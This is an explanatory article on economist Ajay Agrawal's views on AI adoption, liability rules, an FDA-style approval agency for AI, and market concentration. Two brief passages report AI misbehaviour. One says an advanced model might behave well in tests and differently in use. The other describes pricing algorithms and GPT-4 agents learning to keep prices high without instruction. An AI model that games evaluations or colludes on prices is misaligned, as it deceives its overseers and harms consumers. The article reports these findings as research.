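# Ajay Agrawal's views on AI regulation, liability and economic policy

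## The economic reasoning behind Agrawal's policy views

Ajay Agrawal is an economist at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) changes the work of firms and governments. With two Toronto colleagues, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, he wrote *Prediction Machines* (2018) and *Power and Prediction* (2022), in which they treat AI as a fall in the price of a single input, prediction. He came to the subject through the Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for science-based start-ups that he founded in 2012. In its first year, a graduate student came to the lab planning to use deep learning to predict which molecules would bind to which proteins. Within a year or so, others had come who were using deep learning to detect bank fraud and early signs of Alzheimer's disease.

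Agrawal has a financial as well as an academic interest in the subject. His *Disclosure* page lists book royalties, paid speaking and consulting, shares in several technology companies, and economics research with Google. He also co-founded Intrepid Growth Partners, an investment firm, and Sanctuary AI, which makes humanoid robots. An October 2025 version of the disclosure, on the website of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, adds that the Creative Destruction Lab paid him as its director and that he sat on the boards of Sanctuary and the services company Genpact. He stands to gain from most of these interests if AI spreads faster, and much of his advice supports faster adoption, so there is reason to treat his accounts of what start-ups want from government with some caution.

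### Cheap prediction

Agrawal uses "prediction" to mean much more than forecasting. Goldfarb's 2022 slides, *Power and Prediction*, define it as using information one has to generate information one lacks. Medical diagnosis fits this definition because the doctor uses symptoms to infer their cause. Translation fits it too. In *The Economics of AI*, a Technology Policy Institute podcast interview from May 2024, Agrawal described how engineers gave up on teaching machines the rules of grammar and instead fed them thousands of professionally translated documents in pairs. Given a new English sentence, the system predicts the Spanish translation. Driving, vision and writing text also became prediction problems.

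Agrawal treats AI as cheaper prediction, and the rest of his argument follows from ordinary price theory. When something gets cheaper, people use more of it. Banks that already used statistics to catch fraud do more of that, and engineers apply prediction to problems nobody had thought of as prediction problems. Cheaper machine prediction also lowers the value of human prediction, which is a substitute for it. It raises the value of complements, the things people use together with it, much as cheaper golf clubs raise the demand for golf balls. Agrawal names three complements: the data that trains the models, the judgment that turns a prediction into a decision, and the action that follows.

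Judgment is the most important of these, and Agrawal describes it as deciding how bad a mistake would be. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb formalized the idea in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action, which has the same payoff whatever happens, and a risky action, whose payoff depends on the state of the world. Judgment is the mental effort of working out those payoffs.

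A bank deciding whether to approve a card payment shows how the pieces fit (the figures are invented). Blocking the payment is the safe action and pays nothing. Approving it earns the bank G if the payment is genuine and loses L if it is fraudulent. If q is the probability of fraud, approving makes sense when

(1 − q)G > qL, or equivalently q < G/(G + L).

The AI estimates the chance that a payment is fraudulent, but not the gain from approving a genuine payment or the loss from approving a fraudulent one. If a fraud costs the bank $99 and a genuine payment earns it $1, the bank should block any payment with more than a 1% chance of being fraudulent. If managers decide that a smooth payment is worth $11 because it keeps the customer, the cut-off rises to 10%. A payment with a 5% chance of fraud would be blocked under the first valuation and approved under the second, even though the AI is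 the same.

Agrawal's favourite precedent is accounting. Accountants once spent most of their time on sums and trained by adding up the numbers in a phone book. Spreadsheets made that skill nearly worthless, but there are still plenty of accountants, who now decide what to calculate and what to do with the answer. He expects other professions to change in the same way.

How far that holds depends on whether judgment stays with people. In 2024, Agrawal told the Technology Policy Institute that there had been "zero advance in machines having judgment". His co-author Avi Goldfarb was more guarded in a 2026 podcast interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*. He accepted that a machine with enough data can in principle learn to predict judgment, a point he credited to the economist Andrea Prat. But he said that the data may never be sufficient, that tastes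 change, and that organisations leave many of their goals unspoken. In the formal paper, prediction and judgment are complements only "as long as judgment is not too difficult".

Agrawal's version looks too strong. A system that infers the bank's cut-off from years of managers' decisions has in practice taken over part of their judgment. Goldfarb's narrower claim that someone's wants must determine the payoffs as long as machines serve people is easier to defend. But it concerns where goals come from and does not guarantee that many people will earn a living by supplying them.

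### The taxi and the route finder

The first book dealt mostly with what AI could do. "We had focused on the supply side and we underappreciated demand," Agrawal told Katsomitros in about 2023, in *Harnessing the predictive powers of AI*. The firms that adopted AI quickly were those that could add it to one step without changing anything else, which Agrawal and his co-authors call a point solution. A system solution redesigns the whole organisation or industry, including its roles, incentives and rules, around what AI can predict.

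His standard example is the taxi. London cab drivers study for about three years to memorise the city, then sit an exam with questions about the fastest route between two places at a particular time. They would benefit from predictions of the best route to a destination and the best place to find their next passenger. Software that gave licensed drivers both predictions would be a point solution, because it would save them time but leave the rest of the taxi trade unchanged.

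Uber built a different system around navigational prediction. If a phone can find the route, a driver no longer needs three years of study, and nearly anyone with a car can do the job. Agrawal said that about 200,000 people drove taxis or limousines professionally before Uber, and that between 3 and 4 million drove for Uber by 2024. He did not name a country or a source, so the figures are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

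Katsomitros's earlier article summarised the authors' view as that nothing changed for existing drivers. But when Scott Wallsten pointed out in the 2024 interview that the trained drivers' knowledge had become useless, Agrawal agreed that a community had "paid a price", and said society would face some version of the same trade-off across the economy.

*Artificial intelligence adoption and system‐wide change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2024) offers a formal explanation of why so few firms attempt the redesign. Relying on AI makes decisions vary more, which creates difficulties elsewhere in an organisation when its tasks interlock. Managers also earn bonuses and promotions under the existing arrangements, which gives them little reason to change. Agrawal compares the result to an immune system rejecting a transplant, and thinks a new entrant usually makes the big change. In *The Economics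 of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025), he identified change management and incentives, rather than the technology, as the main barrier.

Laws are also part of the system, and old rules that have nothing to do with AI can block a redesign their writers did not foresee. During the covid pandemic, the three economists helped set up a rapid-testing programme for workplaces, which they saw as a way of predicting who was infectious. According to Katsomitros, rules on privacy, data security and waste disposal got in the way, and the group worked with twelve Canadian firms to clear these obstacles before more than 2,000 organisations adopted the programme.

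### Diffusion and consequences

In *Economic Policy for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb applied this economics to government policy. They drew heavily on a conference of economists in Toronto in September 2017, and many of the opinions in the paper are other people's. Their own contribution was mainly to sort policies into those that affect diffusion, meaning how fast and in what form AI spreads through the economy, and those that address the consequences once it has spread.

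Agrawal and his coauthors focused on privacy, trade and liability because these seemed likely to affect AI in distinctive ways, whereas research funding and patent law affect the diffusion of any technology. Privacy matters because data is an input to AI. They cited work by Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker suggesting that European rules on online tracking made banner advertising 65% less effective relative to American advertising, and work by Amalia Miller and Tucker showing that privacy restrictions slowed the adoption of electronic medical records, which save lives. They acknowledged that none of this evidence concerned AI. They also wrote that if privacy is a fundamental right, society should be willing to give something up for it.

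On trade, Agrawal and his co-authors worried that countries might loosen privacy protection to get ahead in AI, and suggested that trade agreements could set common standards, as some do for labour and the environment. The worry applies only if the profits from AI stay in the country that develops it, and they thought it unclear whether that would happen. On liability, they argued that firms may hold back on AI when it is unclear who would pay for a failure.

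The consequences group consists of education policy, the social safety net and antitrust enforcement. The questions here are who loses work, who gets the income and whether a few firms come to dominate.

The division between diffusion and consequences is useful, but it skews the discussion. Privacy and liability rules exist largely to protect people from harm, and liability rules also decide who gets compensation, which is clearly a consequence. Classifying them under diffusion presents them mainly as things that speed AI up or slow it down. Agrawal and colleagues did state the aim as a balance between encouraging diffusion and protecting "societal values", but on privacy they cited measurements of what regulation costs and none of the harm it prevents.

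### Too slowly, not too quickly

Agrawal and his coauthors interpreted the economic debate in 2018 to mean that, if AI raises productivity, "the worry is that it will diffuse too slowly not too quickly". They cited Jason Furman and Austan Goolsbee, both former chairs of the White House Council of Economic Advisers.

Agrawal and colleagues expected AI to be a general-purpose technology, one that most industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Historically, such technologies have been slow to raise productivity. Agrawal and colleagues reproduced a comparison by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson suggesting that portable power, including the electric motor, may have taken close to fifty years to show up in labour productivity. Electric motors cut energy bills, but the larger gain came from a system solution, in which manufacturers used the motors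 to rethink the design and location of factories.

This history justifies government action only if government can shorten the lag. Looser rules will help if rules, or the absence of clear ones, are causing the delay, but they will not help much if firms need years of trial and error to find a better way of working. Agrawal leans towards the regulatory explanation, most of all in medicine. Asked in about 2023 about calls to pause AI research, he told Katsomitros that people were already dying because friction had slowed the use of AI in health care, but he did not estimate how many.

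AI may not repeat the old pattern. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) argues that much of the necessary investment in data, computing power and the cloud is already in place, and that for many users generative AI is just another app. That is a good reason to expect point solutions to spread quickly, but a weaker one to expect quick redesigns, because a hospital that installs an app still has to reorganise its work.

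The US productivity figures fit slow diffusion of AI, but they would look much the same if AI's effect were simply modest. In a 2026 essay, Syverson reported that output per hour had grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from about 1.5% in the 2010s, but the acceleration began while AI investment was still small. Productivity growth tended to rise more in sectors that used more AI, though the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. The figures may also be misleading for years, because when a firm pays staff to reorganise its work around AI, its accounts show the expense but no matching output. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later. In earlier work with Brynjolfsson and Rock, Syverson found that the first phase could last well over a decade.

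### The case the authors set aside

Agrawal and colleagues limited their historical argument to machine learning, leaving out artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do what human intelligence does, as "still-speculative". They noted that experts at an October 2017 conference disagreed widely about when it would arrive. Ben Goertzel expected it in seven years, Richard Sutton gave 2040 as a median guess, Gary Marcus said 30 to 70 years, and many others said never. If it were imminent, Agrawal and colleagues wrote, past technologies would probably be a poor guide, and the key challenge would be for institutions to keep up.

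AI has since moved much closer to that case. It has solved the Navier–Stokes problem and a series of other open problems in mathematics. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, described these results as an existential crisis for mathematicians. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimated that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the 35-person Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it.

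Agrawal's emphasis has shifted accordingly. In 2025 Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek reported in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* that leading laboratories and researchers were converging on a prediction that AI would match or exceed people in virtually all cognitive domains, perhaps within a decade. In July 2026 the three and Tom Cunningham of the evaluation group METR organised a statement signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers. Its argument, as summarised in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), was that AI could bring a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. Korinek said that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but might have only a few years to adapt to AI. Agrawal said governments could not wait for the full transformation while relying on institutions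 built for a world without accurate machine prediction.

Agrawal still holds his older view. In a mid-2026 interview with The Peak, a Canadian business publication, he described AI as making prediction cheap. He asked the interviewer to imagine twelve Nobel laureates arriving at the office for a year, and guessed that nobody would know what to do with them for the first few months. He calls this a "genius supply shock" and expects organisations to take time to absorb it. His 2026 position departs from the 2018 paper in holding that machines are improving fast, but he still expects organisations to change slowly.

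Other economists disagree mostly about how AI will affect the economy. Hemmadi (2026), in *Prominent economists and tech leaders say AI’s impact must be studied*, noted that the July signatories included both Daron Acemoglu, who expects little productivity growth from AI soon, and Chad Jones, who thinks AI could greatly accelerate growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found the same split among the experts they surveyed. The experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

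## Liability rules and government testing of AI

Agrawal and his co-authors feared in 2018 that AI would spread too slowly. If it does, unclear liability is one cause that governments could address. Liability is a firm's legal duty to compensate people for harm. Much of it comes from tort law, which exists both to compensate the injured and to deter companies from causing harm.

Agrawal and his co-authors argued that a clear rule about who pays for crashes should bring self-driving cars to market sooner. A self-driving car needs sensors, a telecommunications network, the vehicle itself and AI software, and a different company may supply each. Because the person in the car can take fewer precautions than a driver, more of the liability shifts to these producers. If nobody knows which producer will pay for a crash, each has to allow for the possibility of paying for all of it, and all of them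 may hold back. Agrawal and his co-authors expected liability to shift similarly in medicine, from doctors and hospitals to the makers of surgical robots and diagnostic software.

### Evidence from medical devices

The evidence they cited on liability and innovation was mixed. Michael Porter argued in 1990 that American product liability was so extreme and uncertain that it held innovation back. Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that industries with more potential liability did more research and development, except where the risk was very high. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in 2017 that medical-device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. The last two results probably arose because the threat of a lawsuit makes safer products worth inventing.

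A later study, Galasso and Luo's *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019), bears more directly on the problem of many makers. It examines what happened after Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Many patients sued DuPont instead, because it had supplied the polymer and had money. Suppliers faced lawsuits out of proportion to what they earned from implants, and a growing number stopped selling to implant makers. Patenting of implants other than the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits fell 36% relative to other medical devices. Patenting fell more at American firms than at foreign ones, which could more easily buy polymers abroad, so the loss of supplies probably mattered more than any general loss of faith in implants. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually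 recovered four to five years later.

A company that sells a general-purpose AI model to a medical start-up is in much the same position as DuPont, and Galasso and Luo named AI as a natural setting for the problem. But clarity alone would not have solved it, because a law that plainly made polymer suppliers pay for every failed implant would also have driven them out of the market. Exempting the suppliers from liability seems to have helped, but it leaves patients with nobody to sue when the implant maker is bankrupt. Agrawal and his co-authors called for a clear assignment of liability but did not propose an answer to the harder question of who should bear it.

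Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves seem to do less damage. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. Lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and while one was active, the defendant was about 40% less likely to submit a new device of the same type to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The decline did not spread to other types of device and ended soon after the litigation did. Devices introduced during and after litigation were also safer. These effects are milder than those in Porter's account, but seven years would cover several generations of AI models.

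### Auditing algorithms and people

Agrawal and colleagues saw a second liability risk in biased algorithms. They described a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of online advertisements for science and engineering education, which reached more men than women although nobody had intended it. Because the pricing algorithms charged more to reach women, another algorithm, designed to get the most clicks per dollar, saved the advertiser money by showing the ads to men. Citing Ben Edelman, Agrawal and his co-authors warned that a firm can be liable for such bias even when it is unintended.

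They also pointed out that algorithms are easier to audit than people. An auditor can rerun a lending algorithm on the same application with only the applicant's sex changed, which nobody can do with a loan officer. So a bank that replaced its loan officers with less biased software might face more lawsuits, and might keep the loan officers for that reason.

This is plausible, but they gave no example of a firm that had done so. Auditability also helps the firm, which can look for bias before launch, correct it and show a court the results. The distortion would shrink if courts compared an algorithm with the staff it replaced, though a lenient version of that test would excuse any bias smaller than the staff's.

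The 2018 paper raises the concern that countries could enter a "race to the bottom" on privacy, but it also gives reasons for doubt. Consumers may stay out of a market if they do not trust firms with their data. Countries with strict rules might specialise in something else, much as nineteenth-century Switzerland, where patents were weak, concentrated on clock-making skills that were hard to copy. Regulatory races also do not always lower standards. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An FDA for AI?* that Europe once approved drugs on easier terms than the United States and then moved towards the American standard.

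### An FDA for every regulated industry

By May 2024, Agrawal personally wanted much more than clear liability rules. When Scott Wallsten of the Technology Policy Institute asked what policymakers should do, Agrawal said that if he could work on only one AI policy, it would be an equivalent of the FDA for every regulated industry that is going to adopt AI. He wanted these agencies so that there would be more AI, not less.

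Agrawal reasons that most products, such as light switches, are deterministic, but drugs and AI are probabilistic. In a drug trial of a thousand people, 990 might do well or notice nothing while ten become very ill, and nobody can predict which ten. The FDA therefore weighs the benefit to the many against the harm to the few, and Agrawal thinks AI needs the same treatment. A company would submit its AI to a regulator, which would test it on a wide range of simulated cases, including as many unusual ones as possible, and approve it if the benefits far outweighed the harms. The company would have to resubmit the AI after every update. Because the tests would not involve human subjects, they would be much faster and cheaper than a drug trial.

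Wallsten said this sounded like an enormous bureaucracy and asked whether Agrawal would want to impose it on the start-ups in his Creative Destruction Lab. Agrawal replied that many of them would love it. He said unclear regulation was one of their main obstacles, and a known set of tests would give them and their investors a target, as clinical trials do in biotech. Agrawal has a stake in start-ups attracting investment. He also conceded that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised large amounts of capital while the rules on copyright and much else were unsettled. Uncertainty probably matters more to a small company selling to insurers or hospitals, because those customers are regulated themselves.

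Agrawal would not create an agency to regulate AI in work that is unregulated when people do it. Insurance underwriting already has rules against discrimination, so in his view an underwriting AI should obey them and pass a test before use. Customer service has no comparable regulator, and he saw no reason to create one. He said that a court case involving a Canadian airline, whose chatbot had given a customer wrong advice, was making companies think about their liability without any need for government intervention.

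British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal had decided that case, a small claim called *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), three months earlier. Jake Moffatt had booked flights after a grandmother's death, relying on the chatbot's advice that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the airline's website ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

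The outcome supports Agrawal's view that existing law can handle some AI mistakes. But the case was easy because it involved a single company, its own website and a customer who had kept a screenshot. The tribunal did not have to divide the loss between an airline and a software supplier, the situation that worried Agrawal and his co-authors in 2018.

### When is 98% good enough?

Agrawal's illustration of a system worth approving was one with a great outcome 98% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. If a good outcome is worth B and a bad one costs H, the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm when

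0.98B > 0.02H, or equivalently H < 49B.

In an invented example, an AI decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first. If a correct decision is worth $100, the AI is worth approving on this test only if a wrong one costs less than $4,900. But someone has to make these decisions anyway, so it is more useful to compare the AI with the nurses who make them now. The table gives the average net value per patient.

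| Cost of a wrong decision | AI, 98% correct | Nurses, 95% correct | Nurses, 99% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $78 | $45 | $89 |
| $10,000 | −$102 | −$405 | −$1 |

If a mistake costs $10,000, the AI fails the simple test, even though it would be a large improvement on nurses who are right 95% of the time. If a mistake costs $1,000, the AI passes, even though it would do worse than nurses who are right 99% of the time. Compared with those nurses, it is worth using only if it saves more than $11 per patient in other costs.

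Agrawal did not say what an agency should compare an AI with, although his remarks on insurance and customer service suggest that he would accept human performance as the standard. In the example, the simulation can estimate the 98%, but someone still has to decide how bad a wrong decision is. This is what Agrawal means by judgment, and a national agency would be exercising it on behalf of hospitals and patients who might disagree.

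### Did the FDA create the drug market?

Agrawal bases his claim that testing would speed up AI on the history of drug regulation. Before the FDA, he said, customers could not tell a real treatment from snake oil, so nobody would invest a billion dollars in developing a drug. Once the government tested drugs, the market grew rapidly.

There is good theoretical support for this. Katz (2007), in *Pharmaceutical Lemons*, argued that drug regulation certifies quality in a way that private firms may find hard to match. Without certification, buyers who cannot tell good drugs from bad will not pay enough to make good ones worth developing. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, built a mathematical model in which the regulator has a higher standard than the firm. To meet it, the firm runs more experiments than it otherwise would.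 The results make buyers less uncertain about quality, so they buy more of the product and switch more readily to better ones, even if regulation does little to improve quality itself. However, the model leaves out some of the costs of approval, and Carpenter and his colleagues said it was not a complete case for setting up an FDA.

The history is harder to interpret than Agrawal suggests. As Carpenter and Ezell recount, a 1906 law at first allowed the federal government only to inspect and remove medicines already on sale. The government began reviewing medicines before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. Pharmacology, statistics and clinical trials advanced over the same decades, and their contribution to the industry's growth is hard to separate from the FDA's.

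Evidence from cases where the FDA relaxed its rules is less favourable to Agrawal. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared types of medical device that the FDA moved into a less regulated class with similar types that it did not move. Moving from the strictest class to the middle one raised patent filings and FDA submissions by 140% to 315%, with no significant rise in serious adverse events. Innovation increased most among small firms with little regulatory experience, which resemble the start-ups that Agrawal expects to welcome approval. Rogers cites a survey of mostly early-stage firms that put the average cost of dealing with the FDA at $75 million for a device in the strictest class and $24 million for one in the middle class, so small companies may be unable to afford compliance even when the rules are clear.

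But Rogers studied established devices, whose faults manufacturers and regulators mostly understood. Rogers accepts that strict review makes more sense for risky new inventions, and much of today's AI is closer to those. The results are therefore a better argument for relaxing approval as a type of AI matures than for never requiring it.

The FDA already reviews medical AI, so its record is a more direct test of Agrawal's proposal. *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion article in RealClearHealth, cites one review that found 97% of AI devices for ophthalmology were available in the European Union and only 8% in the United States. It cites another that found the FDA had authorised one of 26 digital pathology devices on sale in Europe and Britain. These figures do not measure the quality of the missing devices, but they show that having an FDA is not enough to bring AI to market quickly.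 Agrawal's proposal therefore depends heavily on simulation being as fast as he expects.

Agrawal did not say whether approval would protect a company from lawsuits, as it often does for medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked many state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review, and Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over such devices then fell. Similar protection for AI would give companies the legal certainty that Agrawal and his co-authors wanted in 2018, but it might also make companies less careful. Rogers studied devices that the FDA moved into its least regulated class, where firms can no longer defend themselves in court by showing that they complied with the agency's requirements. Serious adverse events fell after the move, mainly among larger firms, which had more to lose in court.

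### Rare failures, shared failures and updates

Simulation can cover far more cases than clinical trials can. To show with 95% confidence that an AI fails less than once in a million cases, an agency would need about three million independent tests without a failure. That is impossible with patients but may be affordable in software. This calculation holds only if the simulated cases resemble the ones the AI will handle in practice.

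Carpenter and Ezell doubt that regulators know enough to make tests resemble real use. Drug regulators know where to look for most of the danger, starting with the liver. With advanced general-purpose AI, regulators may not be able to list the possible harms, let alone estimate their probabilities. Financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis but did not include a large enough fall in house prices. An advanced model might also learn to behave well in tests and differently in use. These objections apply less to testing a narrow underwriting or driving system, whose typical failures are familiar.

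Copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose hospitals use the same AI for a thousand decisions a day, and it is right 98% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, about 20 decisions go wrong each day, and staff can probably catch or repair some of them. If instead a single flaw makes every copy fail on 2% of days, all thousand decisions go wrong on about seven days a year and none on the others. The average success rate is the same in both cases, so a test that measures only that rate cannot distinguish them. An agency would also need to test for shared causes of failure, such as a change in the format of hospital records.

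Critics object most to how an approval system would handle updates. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contrasts drugs, which typically take 10 to 15 years to develop, with AI models, which are replaced within 10 to 15 months. It also argues that large firms can survive delays that would ruin a start-up. Agrawal answers that software tests are quick, but this addresses only part of the objection. If a supplier changed the model underlying a start-up's product, the start-up would have to seek approval again. Waiting for approval could also keep a faulty version in use after the company had fixed it. An agency could approve some kinds of change in advance, but it would first have to decide which changes are minor, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that even small modifications can change a model's risk.

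Agrawal also said little about supervision between updates. The FDA has a poor record of supervising drugs after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the agency approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

### Industry agencies and frontier AI laws

Most of the debate about an "FDA for AI" concerns licensing the most advanced general-purpose models, which differs from Agrawal's proposal. Kevin Hassett, the director of the US National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering requiring such models to be "proven safe" before release, but the White House later partly retreated. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works when regulators can identify the product, its maker and its likely harms, and can check whether the required testing was done. They concluded in 2024 that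 frontier AI might not yet meet these conditions. An insurer or a carmaker comes much closer to meeting them. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) likewise found that FDA-style review fits particular applications best, and suggested that financial regulation, which addresses risks that spread through a system, might be a better model for general-purpose AI.

State governments have begun to regulate the developers instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements, and an Illinois law of July 2026 adds annual independent audits from 2028. These laws are weaker than Agrawal's proposal in that none makes a developer wait for government approval. But they apply to the developer whatever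 people use the model for, while each of his agencies would see only the uses within one industry.

His design leaves some of the largest risks uncovered. Someone who uses a general-purpose model to plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon is not a customer of any regulated industry. Thieves could also steal a dangerous model before its developer had sold it or submitted it to anyone. His rule of leaving unregulated work alone also does not account for scale. A faulty chatbot can mislead millions of customers, compared with the few a day that a dishonest salesperson can reach, and few of them will go to a tribunal over C$650.

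The two approaches could support each other. The AI Now Institute argues that regulators cannot properly evaluate an application without documentation of the underlying model and its training data. A hospital start-up that rents its model from a large developer does not have that information, so the kind of agency Agrawal wants would need the power to get it from the developer.

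## Concentrated power and competition

Agrawal and his co-authors have written about a firm's power over its market, the power to make decisions inside an organisation, and the position of countries that depend on foreign technology. A remedy for one may do nothing for the others. Breaking up a dominant software company would not stop a hospital chain from using software to move decisions from its doctors to its head office. And even if a dozen American AI companies competed for Canada's business, Canada could lose access to all of them if the US government restricted exports.

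### Does more data lead to monopoly?

In 2018 Agrawal and colleagues set out a statistical argument against worrying about monopoly in AI and a commercial argument for it. The statistical argument came partly from Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist. In theory, the typical error of a prediction falls with the square root of the number of observations:

error = k/√n,

where n is the number of observations and k depends on how hard the problem is. A firm must therefore quadruple its data to halve its error. An extra observation also improves accuracy only an eighth as much for a firm that has 4 million of them as for a firm that has 1 million. On this argument, AI is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

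The commercial argument is that a slightly better product may attract most customers. They then supply its maker with more and better data, which extends the product's lead. Additional data can therefore bring increasing returns in business value even as its returns in accuracy diminish.

Suppose two taxi apps predict when a car will arrive (the figures are invented). The leader has trained on 1.21 million past trips and its rival on 1 million. If error falls with the square root of the number of trips, the leader's error is about 9% smaller, since √1.21 is 1.1. That could mean an error of 10 minutes against 11. Over the next year customers take 2.4 million more trips, and each app trains only on its own.

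| | Leader's error | Rival's error | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10.0 minutes | 11.0 minutes | 9% |
| After a year, if customers split evenly | 7.1 minutes | 7.4 minutes | 4% |
| After a year, if 90% choose the leader | 6.0 minutes | 9.9 minutes | 39% |

The lead shrinks if passengers hardly notice a minute's difference, and grows to almost four minutes if nearly all of them pick the more accurate app. An antitrust authority that measured only how much data each firm held could not tell which would happen. The example also leaves out errors that no amount of data can remove, such as those caused by a burst tyre. The larger these errors are, the less a lead in data matters.

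For large language models, returns to data seem to diminish even faster than the square-root rule implies. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) discusses a formula that Google DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022. In this formula, the part of the error that more data can remove is inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 0.28, rather than 0.5 as in the square-root rule. A firm with 21% more data would therefore cut that part by about 5%, compared with 9% in the taxi example.

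The industry became concentrated anyway. Kasy, an economist at Oxford, attributes this to the cost of scale. Companies found they could keep improving their models by buying more data and computing power, which universities and other non-commercial developers could not afford to do. OpenAI alone had raised $57.9 billion by early 2026. When returns diminish, each further improvement costs more than the last, so fewer organisations can pay for it. Diminishing returns, which the 2018 paper presented as a reason not to expect antitrust problems, are therefore compatible with an industry of a few very large firms.

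In *Chipping In*, an April 2026 commentary for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, Schwanen accepted that large global companies hold significant positions in AI infrastructure and advanced models. But he found competition dynamic, with new entrants and open-source models widening access, and warned regulators against rigid assumptions about market boundaries. A taxi app that can rent a good model from any of several developers does not need to train its own. It may still need its own customers' data, so the feedback loop in the example could produce a monopoly in taxi apps even while model developers compete fiercely.

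Agrawal and his co-authors concluded only that antitrust enforcement might become more important as AI spread. They did not propose a rule on mergers or data sharing. Kasy is more specific about platforms such as social networks, which attract people because others have already joined. He argues that companies deliberately create this advantage by preventing their users from connecting with users of other platforms, whereas customers of different phone companies can call each other. Requiring platforms to connect would make it easier for people to leave. It would do less to reduce the taxi app's advantage, which comes from its records of past trips.

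### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

The 2018 paper raised another antitrust concern, which it credited to Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke. Competing firms might hand their pricing to algorithms that learn, without communicating, to keep prices high because all the firms earn more that way. Agrawal and colleagues stressed that this "remains speculative". The AI systems that did well at games at the time chose from a limited set of moves, whereas a firm setting prices for many products has far more options. They thought it more likely that antitrust authorities would use AI to detect collusion between people.

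Evidence for this concern came quickly. In an experiment published in 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning algorithms set prices against each other in a simulated market. With two sellers, the algorithms typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over normal competition. They also learned to punish price cuts. When the experimenters forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high level. But the algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and the market was far simpler than most real ones.

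A study of German petrol stations suggests that something similar happens outside the laboratory. Stephanie Assad and colleagues could not observe which stations had bought pricing software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how the stations set prices. In their 2020 working paper, margins rose by about 9% on average after adoption, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where there were just two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. The researchers could not see the algorithms, but this pattern fits better with software that weakens competition than with software that merely helps each station understand its own customers.

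Language models may remove the need for long training. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went.

In the best-known legal case, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, in August 2024. It alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data, which the company used to keep rents up. That December, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that such software was costing tenants in the affected flats an average of $70 a month. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a settlement that restricts its use of competitors' confidential data, without admitting wrongdoing. Because the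 alleged harm involved a shared supplier, the case is a weak guide to how courts would treat algorithms that separately learned to keep prices high. US law mainly prohibits agreements to fix prices, and these algorithms may keep prices high without one.

Calling collusion speculative was fair in 2018 but no longer is. Agrawal later proposed simulated testing for regulated industries, which could help detect collusion. An authority could run copies of a pricing program against each other and see whether prices settled above the competitive level. But most retail pricing has no regulator to run such tests, and his proposal would not create one.

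### Who makes the decisions?

The "power" in the title *Power and Prediction* is mainly the power to make decisions. Before AI, the same person usually had to supply both the prediction and the judgment. A warehouse manager, for instance, saw who was working well and also decided who should lose their job. If software can measure and predict performance from a distance, someone else can make that decision. In the *Harvard Business Review* article *From prediction to transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022) argued that when predictions become very accurate, decision rights move to wherever judgment is still needed.

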